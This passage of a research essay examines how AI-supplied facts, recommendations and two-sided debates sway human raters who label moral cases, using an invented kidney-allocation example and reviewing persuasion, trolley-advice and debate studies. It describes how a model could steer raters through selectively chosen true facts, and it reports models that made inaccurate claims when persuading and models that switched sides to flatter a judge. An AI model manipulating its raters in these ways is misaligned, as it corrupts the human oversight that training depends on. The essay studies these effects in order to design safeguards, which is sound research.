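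### How a model can steer with true facts

The supplying model could summarize the invented table in any of these ways:

- The transplant raises B's chance of surviving five years by 60 points and A's by 15.
- The transplant gives A 18 more years of life on average and gives B 11.
- The transplant cuts each patient's risk of dying within five years by three quarters.

All three are true. The survival gains favour B, the years of life favour A, and the relative risks make the patients look equal, since each patient's risk of death falls by three quarters, from 20% to 5% for A and from 80% to 20% for B.

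If Nadia reads only the sentence about years of life, which doesn't bear on what she cares about, she keeps her mistaken guess about five-year survival and stays with A. The sentence about survival would have moved her to B. The model's choice of facts determines which of her mistakes are corrected, and a fact-checker would find no errors in either text.

A model can also influence raters through order and vividness, since presentation affects moral judgments even when the content stays the same. A text could open with A's two children waiting for their parent to come home from the dialysis unit and then give B's prognosis as a percentage. This would help the rater vividly imagine only one of the outcomes, whereas Richard Brandt's ideal judge vividly imagines both.

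The model also has to select whose outcomes to include. It could stop at the two patients, or add A's children, B's friends, the cost of dialysis, or the next person on the waiting list. An outcome that the text leaves out may get no weight, because the rater never thinks of it. In the formula the weights stay fixed while the facts change, but for a real rater the list of facts partly determines which weights the rater applies, even when the list is not meant to mislead.

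### More claims, and less accurate ones

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) gives the best evidence on how the quantity of information affects people. In three experiments, 76,977 adults in the UK discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models instructed to argue for a set position. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after, and the researchers compared them with a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

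The researchers gave the models one of eight persuasion strategies at random. Telling a model to concentrate on facts and evidence worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points, against 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Appeals to the listener's moral values did worse than the plain instruction. Across the strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The average correlation between the number of claims and persuasion was 0.76, but the interval of 0.05 to 0.99 leaves its size uncertain. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) likewise links much of the models' advantage over human experts to the number of claims they make.

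When a model made more claims, they were often less accurate. Overall, 81% of claims were accurate according to a model with web search, whose ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. But when the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use information, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. It also made more than 25 claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 otherwise, so a participant would have seen about ten inaccurate claims instead of about two.

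The false claims don't seem to explain the persuasion. Telling a model to fabricate information increased the share of inaccurate claims but did not make the model significantly more persuasive, and Hackenburg and colleagues found no sign that inaccurate claims added anything after adjusting for the total number of claims. But if a larger number of claims is more persuasive whether or not they are true, a model that gives raters eight accurate facts for Patient A and three for Patient B may move them toward A simply because the list is longer. The experiments didn't test this directly, since the models were arguing for one side and the researchers varied the instructions rather than the number of claims.

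A developer could also create the problem by accident. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a reward model to predict which replies would change people's minds and used it to select replies from open-weight models. Persuasion rose by 2.3 points, the number of claims rose by about one per conversation, and the share of accurate claims fell by 2.2 points. A developer who selects the fact summaries that change the most verdicts would be selecting for persuasiveness in much the same way.

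The changes in opinion also faded. After a month, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained, whereas the drop in conspiracy beliefs held for two months. The experiments differ in too many ways for a direct comparison, but a moral verdict is more like an opinion about policy than a belief that someone faked an event, so the persistence that Costello and colleagues found may not carry over to moral verdicts.

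### Checking the facts and how the model chose them

The obvious safeguard is to have the supplying model attach a source to each claim, and have a person or another model confirm that the source supports it before the rater sees anything. This would catch many of the errors that Hackenburg and colleagues found, but it would not prevent the model from selecting facts that favor one side. In the conspiracy dialogues, a professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of GPT-4 Turbo's claims true and none false, according to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*, even though the model argued for one side throughout. Verification is also less useful when good sources disagree about a prognosis. A developer might then have two models argue over the figure in front of the rater.

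A fixed list of outcome types limits the model's freedom to choose which facts raters see. Before anyone sees a case, the developer decides that every kidney summary will give five-year survival and years of life, with and without the transplant, along with quality of life and effects on dependents. The model must fill in every entry for both patients, so it can't mention years of life only when they favour A. It uses the same units for both and writes "unknown" where it has no figure. The developer can also randomize which patient comes first and keep the descriptions to the same length.

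Whoever writes the list then chooses the outcomes, instead of the model. Their choice is easier to inspect, but it isn't neutral. Splitting survival into one-year, five-year and ten-year figures gives it three rows and may make it seem three times as important. Shafiei and colleagues effectively used a fixed list with one entry per option, a negative consequence. This treats the options alike but leaves out any good that either might do. Developers could instead base the list on what people say should matter, as Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg did for kidney allocation, although a list written for typical cases will still miss whatever is unusual about a particular case.

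Alternatively, the rater can ask the model for facts. Nadia would ask about survival and Owen about years of life, and each would get the figure that bears on their own values. Their questions would also give the developer some evidence about those values. But raters can't ask about a consequence that hasn't occurred to them, and someone who already favours A may ask only about A. The model also still words the answers, so it can report the same benefit as 60 points or as three quarters.

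A sensible compromise is to show raters the fixed list first and then let them ask questions. The developer should store the questions and answers with the label, because two raters who asked for different facts have judged slightly different cases.

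## Giving raters a recommendation, with and without reasons

A rater who can question the model can also ask it which patient should get the kidney. Chat models often answer such questions with a recommendation and a few sentences of argument. If the rater then switches from A to B, the argument may have pointed out something the rater had missed, or the rater may have adopted the answer because the model gave it, which philosophers call deference. An experimenter can distinguish these explanations by showing raters the recommendation without the argument. If the argument is what changes raters' minds, the recommendation alone should change far fewer verdicts.

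### ChatGPT on the trolley problem

Most of the early evidence comes from the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In the switch version, a bystander can divert it onto a track where it will kill one person instead. In the bridge version, the bystander can stop it only by pushing a large stranger off a bridge into its path. Most people approve of hitting the switch and disapprove of pushing the stranger.

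For *ChatGPT’s inconsistent moral advice influences users’ judgment*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) asked ChatGPT on 14 December 2022, two weeks after its release, whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. They started a new conversation each time and changed only the wording of the question. ChatGPT sometimes produced an argument for the sacrifice and sometimes one against it, so the researchers had genuine advice on both sides from a single model. They kept three answers of each kind.

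A week later they recruited 1,851 US residents, each of whom read one of the answers and then judged one version of the dilemma. Some were told that the answer came from ChatGPT, and others that the same text came from a human moral adviser. In both dilemmas and with either attribution, participants approved of the sacrifice more when the advice favoured it than when the advice opposed it. In the bridge dilemma, the advice reversed the majority view. The attribution made little difference, although in the bridge dilemma the gap between the two advisers narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.054).

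When Krügel and colleagues asked whether participants would have judged the same way without the advice, 80% said yes. But the judgments participants thought they would have made on their own also differed depending on which advice they had read. Because the advice was assigned at random, many of them must have been wrong about how they would have judged without it. A developer therefore can't learn how much advice influenced raters by asking them afterwards.

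The analysis covers only the 767 participants (41%) who could later identify both their adviser and what it had advised. The researchers planned this exclusion in advance, but people who remembered the advice may have given it more weight, so the effect among ordinary raters could be smaller.

The experiment also lacked a group that received no advice. Ikeda (2024), in *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas*, tried to fill this gap with Japanese participants. In a first sample of 111 people who received no advice, 50.5% approved of hitting the switch and 22.5% approved of pushing the stranger. About three weeks later, 1,814 other people each completed one of four tasks, two of which were the trolley dilemmas, after reading GPT-4 advice attributed to either ChatGPT or an expert.

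The advice shifted verdicts on the switch dilemma but had no significant effect on the bridge dilemma (p = 0.31). Each group contained about 113 people, so an effect large enough to reverse a majority would have been hard to miss. The two studies therefore disagree about the bridge. Ikeda suggests that people resist advice when strong negative emotion drives their decisions. The studies also differed in country, language and model version, and Ikeda describes no exclusion like the one that removed most of the American sample. The people without advice were a separate sample who answered all four tasks together, so they are a weaker comparison than a randomly assigned control group.

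### Taking the argument away

Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl went on to test the argument itself. They described the experiment in *ChatGPT’s advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) and published it in 2026 as *Justification optional*. It had 1,269 participants in eight conditions. The advice either favoured or opposed pushing the man off the bridge, came with or without an argument, and carried the name of either ChatGPT or a human moral adviser. These were the results when the advice carried ChatGPT's name:

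| | Approved of pushing after advice in favour | Approved of pushing after advice against | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice with an argument | 70% | 27% | 43 points |
| Advice without an argument | 77% | 23% | 54 points |

Removing the argument did not weaken the advice. The gap was 11 points wider without it, though a difference of that size could easily be due to chance. If the eight groups were about equal, with about 160 people each, the 95% interval for the argument's effect on the gap is roughly −25 to +3 points. A large contribution from the argument would therefore have been detectable. Participants were also no more willing to accept advice from the human adviser when it came with reasons, so the result is not specific to chatbots.

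This experiment again had no group without advice, so the 54-point gap between the groups advised for and against pushing doesn't show which advice changed people's answers. After advice against pushing, 23 to 27% approved of it, close to the 22.5% that Ikeda found with no advice. If Americans would have answered similarly without advice, nearly all of the gap came from the advice in favour.

That inference is shaky because it compares different countries and differently worded dilemmas, and other evidence points the other way. The first of four experiments on moral advice in Wolff's (2026) dissertation, *What Should (A)I Do?*, included a condition without advice. Across nine dilemmas about sacrificing someone, advice to respect the rule against killing reliably led more people to do so, while advice to save the greater number had little effect. A developer who wants to know which recommendations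 sway raters would need an unadvised group for each type of case.

### A laptop, an uncle and an unreliable adviser

Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, used everyday conflicts between self-interest and consideration for others, rather than dilemmas few people will ever face, such as the trolley problem. In one conflict, someone has promised to sell a laptop to an uncle for $200, then learns it would sell for $300 online. All three studies recruited participants in the UK, who marked what should be done on a slider from −50 (the self-interested option) to 50 (the altruistic one).

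In the first study, 189 people judged six dilemmas, each with four sentences of advice from GPT-4o. The researchers attributed the advice either to the model or to "Frederick Shields, who holds a PhD in philosophy". People who read self-interested advice answered about 13 points lower than those who read altruistic advice. Participants considered the philosopher more reliable than the model (58 against 51 out of 100), but attributing the advice to him did not make it significantly more persuasive.

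The second study tested whether an adviser's record matters. The 490 participants first judged either the laptop dilemma or one about a used car. They then tried out "AdviceAI", which was GPT-4o instructed to be either very useful or useless. When asked how to handle teammates who don't pull their weight, the useless version recommended daily interpretive dance and at least three varieties of potted plants. Participants rated its advice at −33 on a scale from −50 to 50, compared with 38 for the useful version. AdviceAI then appeared to give them advice on their original dilemma, but the researchers had taken this advice from the first study. Participants then judged the dilemma again.

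The adviser's bad record didn't protect participants from its influence. People who read altruistic advice and people who read self-interested advice moved apart by about 24 points after dealing with the useful version, and by about 29 after dealing with the useless one. The difference between these figures is not significant, and given the uncertainty, a bad record is unlikely to have weakened the advice by more than about 5 points. Half of the participants got advice in each direction, so any general drift between a participant's two verdicts cancels out of the comparison. However, Landes and colleagues had chosen these dilemmas from among those where the advice had worked in the first study, so we can't infer much about moral cases in general from the size of the effect.

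In both studies, the reasons in the advice may have persuaded people on their merits, regardless of who gave them. The third study tested this with 663 participants. AdviceAI first helped every participant, then recommended the self-interested option in one of three ways. One group read the same reasons as before, such as that the extra $100 could pay for future upgrades or education. Another read a blunt recommendation followed by a neutral restatement of the dilemma, which kept the length similar. The third group read absurd reasons, such as that laptops might become sentient and feel underappreciated if sold for only $200.

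AdviceAI's recommendation moved answers 6.9 points toward self-interest when it came without reasons. Adding good reasons did not move answers significantly further. When the reasons were absurd, answers moved 6.9 points away from the recommendation.

The study found no significant difference between a recommendation with good reasons and a bare recommendation, but its estimate of the difference is imprecise. The two groups together moved by 8.4 points, which implies that the group with good reasons moved by about 10, against 7 for the bare recommendation. A rough calculation from the published statistics puts the advantage of good reasons somewhere between −1 and 7 points. At the upper end, reasons would double the effect of the recommendation. So the study rules out that reasons account for most of the effect, but not that they make a useful contribution.

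The reversal after absurd reasons should also be interpreted cautiously, because Landes and colleagues did not predict it when they registered the study, and no participants answered twice without advice. If people drift toward altruism on a second reading anyway, that drift explains some of the apparent backlash, and the bare recommendation had a larger effect than it seems.

Participants' accounts of their own thinking did not match how their answers changed. Those who had read good reasons rated the advice as better supported and were more likely to say it had made them rethink, even though their answers had not moved significantly further. Participants also mostly denied that the model's recommendation was itself a reason to change an answer. Asking raters whether the reasons convinced them, or whether the advice affected them, therefore seems to be a poor way to measure influence.

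### An experiment in which reasons did matter

*A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (Venerina, Koch and colleagues, 2026) found nearly the opposite. The study adapted Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, in which confederates of the experimenter unanimously give a wrong answer before the real participant speaks. Its 165 Russian participants judged 18 moral dilemmas. A control group heard no other answers. A second group heard answers from six confederates on a video call, a third from an AI, and a fourth from an AI that added a sentence or two of justification, such as an appeal to minimizing harm. On 12 of the dilemmas, these answers went against what people normally say. The AI was really a set of recordings in a robotic voice, which a confederate played.

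The AI that gave reasons drew people closer to its answers than the AI that gave none, by 0.8 standard deviations, and its influence was not significantly different from that of the human group. But people often agreed with the human group only outwardly. In that group, 56% of participants' spoken answers differed markedly from what they wrote on their individual forms, compared with 2.6% for the AI with reasons and 0.8% for the AI without.

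Each of these groups had only about 41 people, and the description of the conformity score is confusing. Venerina and colleagues measure closeness to "predicted" answers, which they say they derived from the control group. But the scripted answers were supposed to contradict that group. If the score does measure movement toward the script, the result conflicts with both *Justification optional* and the laptop study.

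Part of the conflict may come from repetition. A person can give one surprising recommendation the benefit of the doubt, but has good grounds for thinking the machine is broken after hearing a dozen in a row with no explanation. Participants who were given no reasons told the interviewers roughly this, calling the AI soulless or saying that it needed more training. Those who heard reasons spoke of its knowledge of ethical norms. Even here, then, the reasons may have worked by making the AI look competent, rather than by persuading anyone through their content.

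### Contradicting a verdict that the rater has already given

In partial idealization, the rater has usually reached a first verdict, which the advice can then contradict. *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues, 2026) tested this situation with 56 adults aged 19 to 28 and 74 aged 65 to 83 in Japan. Participants judged both trolley dilemmas on a six-point scale and rated their confidence and the difficulty of the judgment. The experimenter then reminded them of their answer and played a video of ChatGPT writing a case against it from five perspectives. Participants read this case aloud and judged again.

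About a third of the answers crossed from one side of the scale to the other (32% on the switch and 37% on the bridge). Older participants reversed more often (39% against 23% on the switch, and 41% against 32% on the bridge), but the overall age difference was not quite significant (p = 0.08). On the bridge, older participants who reversed scored lower on most of the cognitive tests than those who did not. Age is hard to separate from familiarity with language models, since 84% of the younger group had used one before, compared with 12% of the older group.

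These percentages overstate the effect of the counterargument by an unknown amount, because no one judged twice without reading one. Some answers would have changed anyway, as 14% did over about a week in Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's study of similar dilemmas. The figure within a single session is probably lower but unlikely to be zero.

Participants with low confidence were more likely to reverse their decisions on the switch dilemma, and those who found the decision difficult were more likely to do so on both dilemmas. General trust in AI did not predict reversals on either. Uncertain people may be easier to persuade, but they also waver more when left alone, and the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. Wolff's fourth experiment offers a somewhat better comparison. Participants decided, received advice from an AI or a human, and decided again. Their decisions were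 substantially less stable when the advice opposed their first choice, and AI and human advice had similar effects.

### Why would a bare recommendation work?

Deference to a trusted adviser doesn't explain the evidence well. If people followed the advice because they trusted its source, a human expert should have had a clear advantage over a chatbot, but Krügel, Landes, Wolff and their respective colleagues found no consistent advantage. A useless adviser should have had less influence, but the useless AdviceAI persuaded people as well as the useful one. People with more trust in AI should have shifted their judgments further, but neither Ikeda nor Tamura and colleagues found that trust in AI predicted who would shift.

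Landes and colleagues therefore propose that people defer to individual pieces of advice. Readers check a recommendation for obvious faults and, if they find none, adopt it because it "seems good enough". On this account, reasons matter only because bad ones can disqualify a recommendation. Giving good reasons has the same effect as giving none. This explains why AdviceAI's ridiculous track record did no harm once it gave sensible advice, and perhaps why Venerina's participants dismissed an AI that kept giving strange answers without explanation.

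It remains unclear how well raters filter out arguments with less obvious faults. Landes and colleagues tested this with alien abduction and fortune-telling squirrels, which anyone would catch. An AI model is much more likely to give raters an argument that sounds sensible but relies on an outdated survival rate or ignores one of the patients. If raters check only for obvious faults, they will miss these errors.

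*Justification optional* offers another explanation, that advice gives people an easy way out of a dilemma. Deciding who should die is unpleasant, and a recommendation from anyone lets the participant stop. This would explain why the source hardly matters and why Tamura's participants reversed more often when they found the judgment difficult. Ikeda found that advice also had more influence on people who habitually struggle to make decisions and worry about getting them wrong. Wolff similarly argues that people use moral advice to save effort. But relief can't be the whole explanation. The laptop dilemma is hardly agonizing, and participants in Landes and colleagues' third study started well to the altruistic side (25 on a scale that ends at 50), yet a bare recommendation still moved them.

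The experiments may also have failed to remove the reasons. Anyone who reads the trolley problem knows that five deaths are worse than one and that pushing a man off a bridge is killing him, so an argument that spells this out adds nothing new. Likewise, the bare recommendation in the third study was to choose the option "where you sell the laptop for more money", and the neutral restatement ended by mentioning the $300. Participants could easily work out the case for selling online themselves, and the recommendation may only have prompted them to take it more seriously. If so, participants in both groups were responding to reasons, and the comparison is weak evidence about deference.

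Landes and colleagues partly answer this. Participants who read the good reasons were more likely to say that the advice raised considerations they hadn't thought of, so the reasons were not entirely familiar, but the reasons still made no significant difference. However, a new thought about what to do with $100 is minor. In the conspiracy dialogues, the model's counterevidence was presumably new to many believers, and the effect depended on it, so reasons may matter a good deal when they contain information.

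The kidney case could separate these explanations. Suppose the description leaves out how each patient is doing on dialysis. One group of raters reads only that the model recommends B, while another also reads that A is stable and B will probably die within a year. If deference explains the earlier results, both groups should move about equally far toward B. If people had been supplying familiar reasons themselves, the group with the prognosis should move further, because the other group can't supply a prognosis it doesn't know. Landes and colleagues suspect that deference is especially likely in medical cases, where the details are complex and the outcomes uncertain, so either result is possible.

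For now, a quick check followed by deference is probably the best account of the laptop results, and familiar reasons are a serious alternative for the trolley. Both explanations give a developer cause for concern about recommendations. A verdict that follows the model's recommendation whether or not there is an argument mostly records what the model recommended, and the developer could have obtained that more cheaply by asking the model. (Whether deference also makes the verdict morally worse is a separate question.)

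### Showing the argument without the recommendation

The natural response is to give raters the argument without the recommendation. For example, a rater would read that B will probably die within a year without the kidney, but not that B should get it. Raters would then have to reach a conclusion from the argument instead of adopting one they were given.

The existing experiments don't show whether this works. Let $m_0$ be the share of raters who choose B unaided, $m_R$ the share after a bare recommendation, $m_A$ the share after an argument alone, and $m_{RA}$ the share after both. *Justification optional* and the third laptop study estimate

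$$m_{RA} - m_R,$$

which is what an argument adds for someone who already has a recommendation. The developer needs to know

$$m_A - m_0,$$

which is what an argument does for someone who has none. The two can differ widely. In an invented example, 30% of raters choose B unaided, 50% do so after reading the argument, and 60% do so after a recommendation with or without the argument. The first difference is then zero and the second is 20 points. This would happen if raters stopped weighing reasons once they had seen an answer.

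| | No recommendation | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| **No argument** | Ikeda (a separate sample); Venerina and colleagues | *Justification optional*; Landes and colleagues; Venerina and colleagues |
| **Argument** | None of these experiments | All of these experiments |

Tamura and colleagues came closest to testing reasons without a recommendation, since ChatGPT argued against each participant's verdict rather than just advising them what to do. But each counterargument stated that the sacrifice was appropriate or inappropriate, so participants still knew which answer it supported. In the exercise by Shafiei and colleagues, annotators read about consequences without a recommendation, but the exercise was too small to measure the effect.

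Deleting the sentence that states the recommendation may not hide it, because a rater who reads three arguments for B and none for A can tell that the model favors B. A developer can check for this by having a separate group of people read the text and guess which patient its author would choose, without asking for their own moral judgment. If they guess correctly much more often than chance, the text still implies a recommendation. Including arguments on both sides makes guessing harder but creates other problems.

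The developer also has to decide how the model should respond when a rater asks it for the answer. Krügel and colleagues proposed in 2023 that chatbots should decline to answer moral questions or, ideally, give arguments on both sides with a caveat. They worried that a chatbot might not recognize an everyday question as a moral one. This is less of a problem in a rating task, because the developer knows in advance that every case calls for a moral judgment and can instruct the model accordingly.

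A developer who wants to keep the recommendation, perhaps because raters find it helpful, can measure its influence by giving a random group of raters the recommendation without the argument. If their verdicts shift as far as those of raters who get both, the developer has no evidence that the argument adds anything.

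## Giving raters arguments on both sides

A developer who wants to give raters arguments without giving them an answer can have two models argue opposite sides, a method researchers call debate. Researchers developed it to help people supervise AI models that know more than they do, and almost all of their experiments use factual questions with known answers. Developers therefore have to infer its value for moral questions, mostly from how it works and how it affected people's judgments about facts.

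### How a debate works

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) followed a typical procedure in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They first wrote pairs of statements, one true and one false. In one pair, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which constrained an existing market. The false one was that the government paid for exploratory research and then concluded that such flights weren't viable. The judge, an ordinary person recruited online, chose one statement and rated their confidence from 0 to 100.

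Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then defended their assigned statements. Each had three turns of up to 100 words. Both wrote at the same time in each round, so each could respond only to the other's earlier turns. The researchers also made a second version of every debate with the arguments in the opposite order. After reading the debate, the judge chose a statement again and gave a new confidence rating.

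The usual comparison is consultancy, in which a single model defends one statement and answers the judge's questions. The researchers have the consultant defend each of the two statements in separate runs. Consultancy resembles the one-sided advice in the trolley and laptop experiments, except that the judge can question the consultant.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) let the judge question either AI debater in every round and gave the debaters reference sources to cite.

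### What could expose a bad moral argument

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) write in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* that the technique assumes it is "harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie". In the debate about supersonic airliners, the model defending the true statement pointed to Concorde, which entered commercial service in 1976. The opposing model had to claim that nobody had built a reliable supersonic airliner, and argued that a government can't ban something that doesn't exist. A judge can see that this reply is weak without knowing much about aviation.

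An opponent can expose some errors in moral arguments. If the debater for Patient A claims that Patient B probably wouldn't survive the operation, B's debater can cite the survival figure. If A's debater argues that the patient with more dependents should always come first, B's debater can ask whether a parent of four who is stable on dialysis should come before a parent of two who will die within the month. If either debater appeals to something raters consider irrelevant, such as a patient's wealth, the other can point that out. Raters can recognize a false premise, an inconsistent principle or an irrelevant consideration without knowing the correct verdict.

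But two moral arguments can conflict even when neither contains an error. It may be true both that A would gain more years of life from the kidney and that B would die sooner without it. Each debater can then only argue that its own consideration matters more. Debate can therefore remove mistakes from a moral dispute and still leave the rater to decide how much weight each consideration deserves. The experiments on factual questions can at least show whether debate removes mistakes.

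### How debate affected people judging facts

Rahman and colleagues recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with skeptical ones. The participants judged whether specific claims were true, such as that homemade cloth masks filter less well than surgical masks. Either two copies of GPT-4o debated the claim or one copy acted as a consultant. In the version published at the NeurIPS conference, Rahman and colleagues also cover climate change and report that debate beat consultancy by 4 to 10% across the two subjects.

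In the COVID-19 results, final accuracy was 70.1% after debate and 60.0% after consultancy. Debate's advantage was 15.2 percentage points among people with mainstream views but only 4.7 points among skeptics, where the advantage was not significant (p = 0.2).

The table below compares these results with those of the 2026 study. The percentages of switches in the first two rows were calculated from Rahman and colleagues' published figures.

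| | Correct before | Correct after | Switched to the correct answer | Switched away from it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, debate (448 sessions) | 63.2% | 70.1% | 17% | 10% |
| Rahman and colleagues, consultancy (448 sessions) | 61.4% | 60.0% | 18% | 19% |
| Carro and colleagues, debate (92 people) | 41.3% | 57.6% | 21% | 4% |
| Carro and colleagues, consultancy (80 people) | 51.3% | 48.8% | 20% | 23% |

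In both studies, about as many people switched to the correct answer after debate as after consultancy, but far fewer gave up a correct answer after debate. In Rahman and colleagues' study, people who started with the correct answer abandoned it about half the time when the consultant argued for a falsehood. In a debate, the opponent can answer the false argument. So debate seems to help mainly by protecting people from one-sided persuasion, rather than by correcting more of their mistakes.

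People were also too confident after consultancy. In the 2026 study, their average confidence rose by 16 points after consultancy, even though their accuracy didn't improve. It rose by 10 points after debate. Rahman and colleagues assessed confidence with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a person's stated confidence and whether they were right, so lower is better. The score was 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. Someone who said "50%" every time would score 0.25, so the confidence people reported after consultancy was a worse guide to their accuracy than a constant 50%. If a developer kept only the labels that raters felt sure about, they would be relying on confidence that one-sided arguments inflate.

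The 2026 result is weaker than it may look. Only 41.3% of people were right before the debate, which is below chance, and random changes of answer tend to move such a figure back toward 50%. Neither study had a control group that answered twice without help, so the size of this effect is unknown. It probably explains only a few points of the 16-point gain, since 19 people switched to the correct answer and only 4 switched away. Still, with 92 people, the final 57.6% is not clearly better than chance. By a rough calculation, debate's gain was 19 points larger than consultancy's, with a 95% interval of about 2 to 36. Rahman and colleagues have more data, but their 896 sessions came from only 68 people. The 2026 study also had no domain experts check its statements.

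Carro and colleagues also tested whether people could apply what they had learned. Another 89 people read a debate about one statement and then answered a different question on the same topic. Their accuracy was 50.6% on the first question before the debate and 58.4% on the second question afterward. The 58.4% was not significantly above chance. The researchers suggest that the benefit transfers, because 58.4% is close to the 57.6% for people who answered the original question. But the interval for the difference runs from −15 to +13 points, so the data are consistent with both full transfer and none. Developers shouldn't assume that a rater who has read a good debate about one kidney case will judge the next case any better without a debate.

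Discussing the debate in groups of two to four didn't improve people's accuracy, which was 63.0% after the debate and 62.2% after the discussion. Combining people's separate answers was somewhat more accurate than relying on individuals. When the researchers grouped people who had read the same debate into threes and took a majority vote, the groups' accuracy rose from 43.1% to 62.5%. Voting is a sensible way to reduce error on a factual question, but on a moral question it may simply discard the minority's values.

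### Debates about moral questions

Carro and colleagues deliberately left subjective questions out of the 2026 study. They point out that if a debate changed people's answers to such questions, nobody could tell whether the answers had improved. According to them, the only debate experiment that had used a subjective dataset was their own 2025 study, which had no human judges.

The study started with 300 questions, most of them moral dilemmas. In one, you have promised to drive your brother home from the hospital after minor surgery, but then someone offers you a ticket to a concert you have wanted to attend since childhood. The researchers put every question to four models (o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) and dropped any question where a model's answer changed with the wording, which left 145. The same four models then debated each other, and a weaker model, Claude 3.5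 Haiku, decided who had won.

In part of the experiment, the debaters could choose which side to defend. The researchers told each debater that the judge had a personality likely to make it disagree with the debater's own view. For example, a model that put professional duty above retribution was told that the judge was vindictive and inclined toward vigilante justice. In fact, the judge had no persona and was told to be analytical and objective.

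The models often chose the side that would suit the supposed judge, even though it contradicted the view they had given earlier. They rarely changed sides when they were told nothing about the judge. This is a good reason to assign sides and to tell the debaters nothing about the rater. If a model were told that a rater was a parent, it might build its case around A's children, and the rater would see a debate fitted to views they already held.

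Carro and colleagues also found that models won more often when they defended their own earlier view. They take this as support for the premise of debate. They define lying as defending something you believe to be false, so when a question has no known answer, they consider a model arguing against its own view the closest equivalent to a liar.

The same result is a reason for caution about partial idealization. A model's opinion about who should get a kidney isn't evidence about who should. If the model argues better for the side it agrees with, a debate between two copies of it will tend to move raters toward that side, even if the rules treat both sides equally. Using two different models doesn't solve the problem, because one may be the better debater. When o3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash each argued both sides, o3 won 80% of the time.

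The advantage could have another explanation, however. Many of the questions, such as whether a personal trainer should invent qualifications to impress a client, had a fairly obvious answer. The debaters and the judge probably agreed on these, so the side that a debater believed in would often win because it was easier to defend or because the judge already favoured it. The judge's decisions fit this explanation. In the simultaneous debates, it chose the same side of a given question about 84% of the time, regardless of which models were arguing, and Carro and colleagues conclude that its prior views mattered a good deal.

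This could also explain a result that the researchers call paradoxical. GPT-5-chat rated the arguments a model wrote *against* its own view as clearer, more relevant and better supported by evidence than those the same model wrote for it, although the arguments for the view won more debates. Carro and colleagues suggest that defending a position you reject takes more effort and so produces a more elaborate case, as lying does in people, though they doubt how far the comparison holds. But if the judge was largely following its own opinion, the better argument could easily lose. In either case, a developer can't make a debate fair by giving the two sides arguments with equal quality ratings, because the ratings don't predict which side will persuade the judge.

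A human rater might respond differently from Claude 3.5 Haiku. In the 2026 study, people became more accurate after debates, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% correct to 78.9% when it judged debates without added beliefs, a drop just short of statistical significance. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives the judge new information, and the models already had most of the relevant facts. The 2025 findings are best taken as evidence about how models argue, and only as a hint about how people would judge.

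### The advantage of speaking last

The 2025 study also compared simultaneous debates with sequential ones, in which the second debater reads the first one's new argument before replying. This gives the second debater an extra chance to attack, and the first can't answer its final turn. The second debater won significantly more than half of the 290 debates in every pairing of models except o3 against Gemini 2.0 Flash.

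Simultaneous turns remove the extra chance to attack, but the rater still reads one argument before the other. Swapping the order for a random half of the raters lets the developer measure how much the order matters. Suppose 60% of raters choose B when B's argument comes last and 48% do so when it comes first. The average of 54% is fair to both sides, but at least 12 in every 100 raters would have answered differently in the other order. Their labels still go into the training data, and the developer can't tell which ones they are. On a close case like this one, it may be better to show each rater both orders on different days and discard the verdicts that change with the order.

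### Two sides of the kidney case, and a third

In a possible debate about the kidney, both models have the invented survival table from earlier. B's debater first points out that a transplant would raise B's chance of surviving five years much more than A's, and that B has waited longer. A's debater replies that A would gain more years of life and has two young children. B's debater answers that A will probably still be alive when another kidney becomes available. A's debater replies that the next kidney may not be a match.

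Nadia learns the five-year survival figure that corrects her mistake, because B's debater has an incentive to mention it. Owen gets the figure he needs, on years of life, from the other debater. This is an advantage over a fact sheet from one model, since each debater has an incentive to present facts that the other has an incentive to omit. It works only if both debaters know the facts and use them well.

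Both debaters, though, assume that the kidney should go to the patient with the better case. Some people think instead that A and B have an equal claim to go on living, that neither age nor prognosis should decide between them, and that the fair thing is to draw lots. The original case allowed for this view by letting the rater flip a coin. That option disappeared when the question became a contest between A and B, and neither debater has a reason to bring it back, because neither would win if the rater chose it.

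Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 100 raters read the two-sided debate and 48 choose A while 52 choose B. Another 100 read the same debate with a third model arguing for a lottery, and 20 choose A, 25 choose B and 55 choose the lottery. The first result suggests that raters are almost evenly divided over which patient has the stronger claim, but the second suggests that most of them don't want to compare the patients at all. A reward model fitted to the first set of verdicts would learn a gap of $\ln(0.48/0.52)$, about −0.08, between recommending A and recommending B. It wouldn't learn how to score an answer that recommends a lottery, because no rater compared that answer with anything.

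The factual experiments couldn't show this problem, because the correct answer was always one of the two on offer, which nobody can guarantee for a moral question. Carro and colleagues wrote each pair so that one statement was true, and Rahman and colleagues used claims that were either true or false.

### Equal space is not balance

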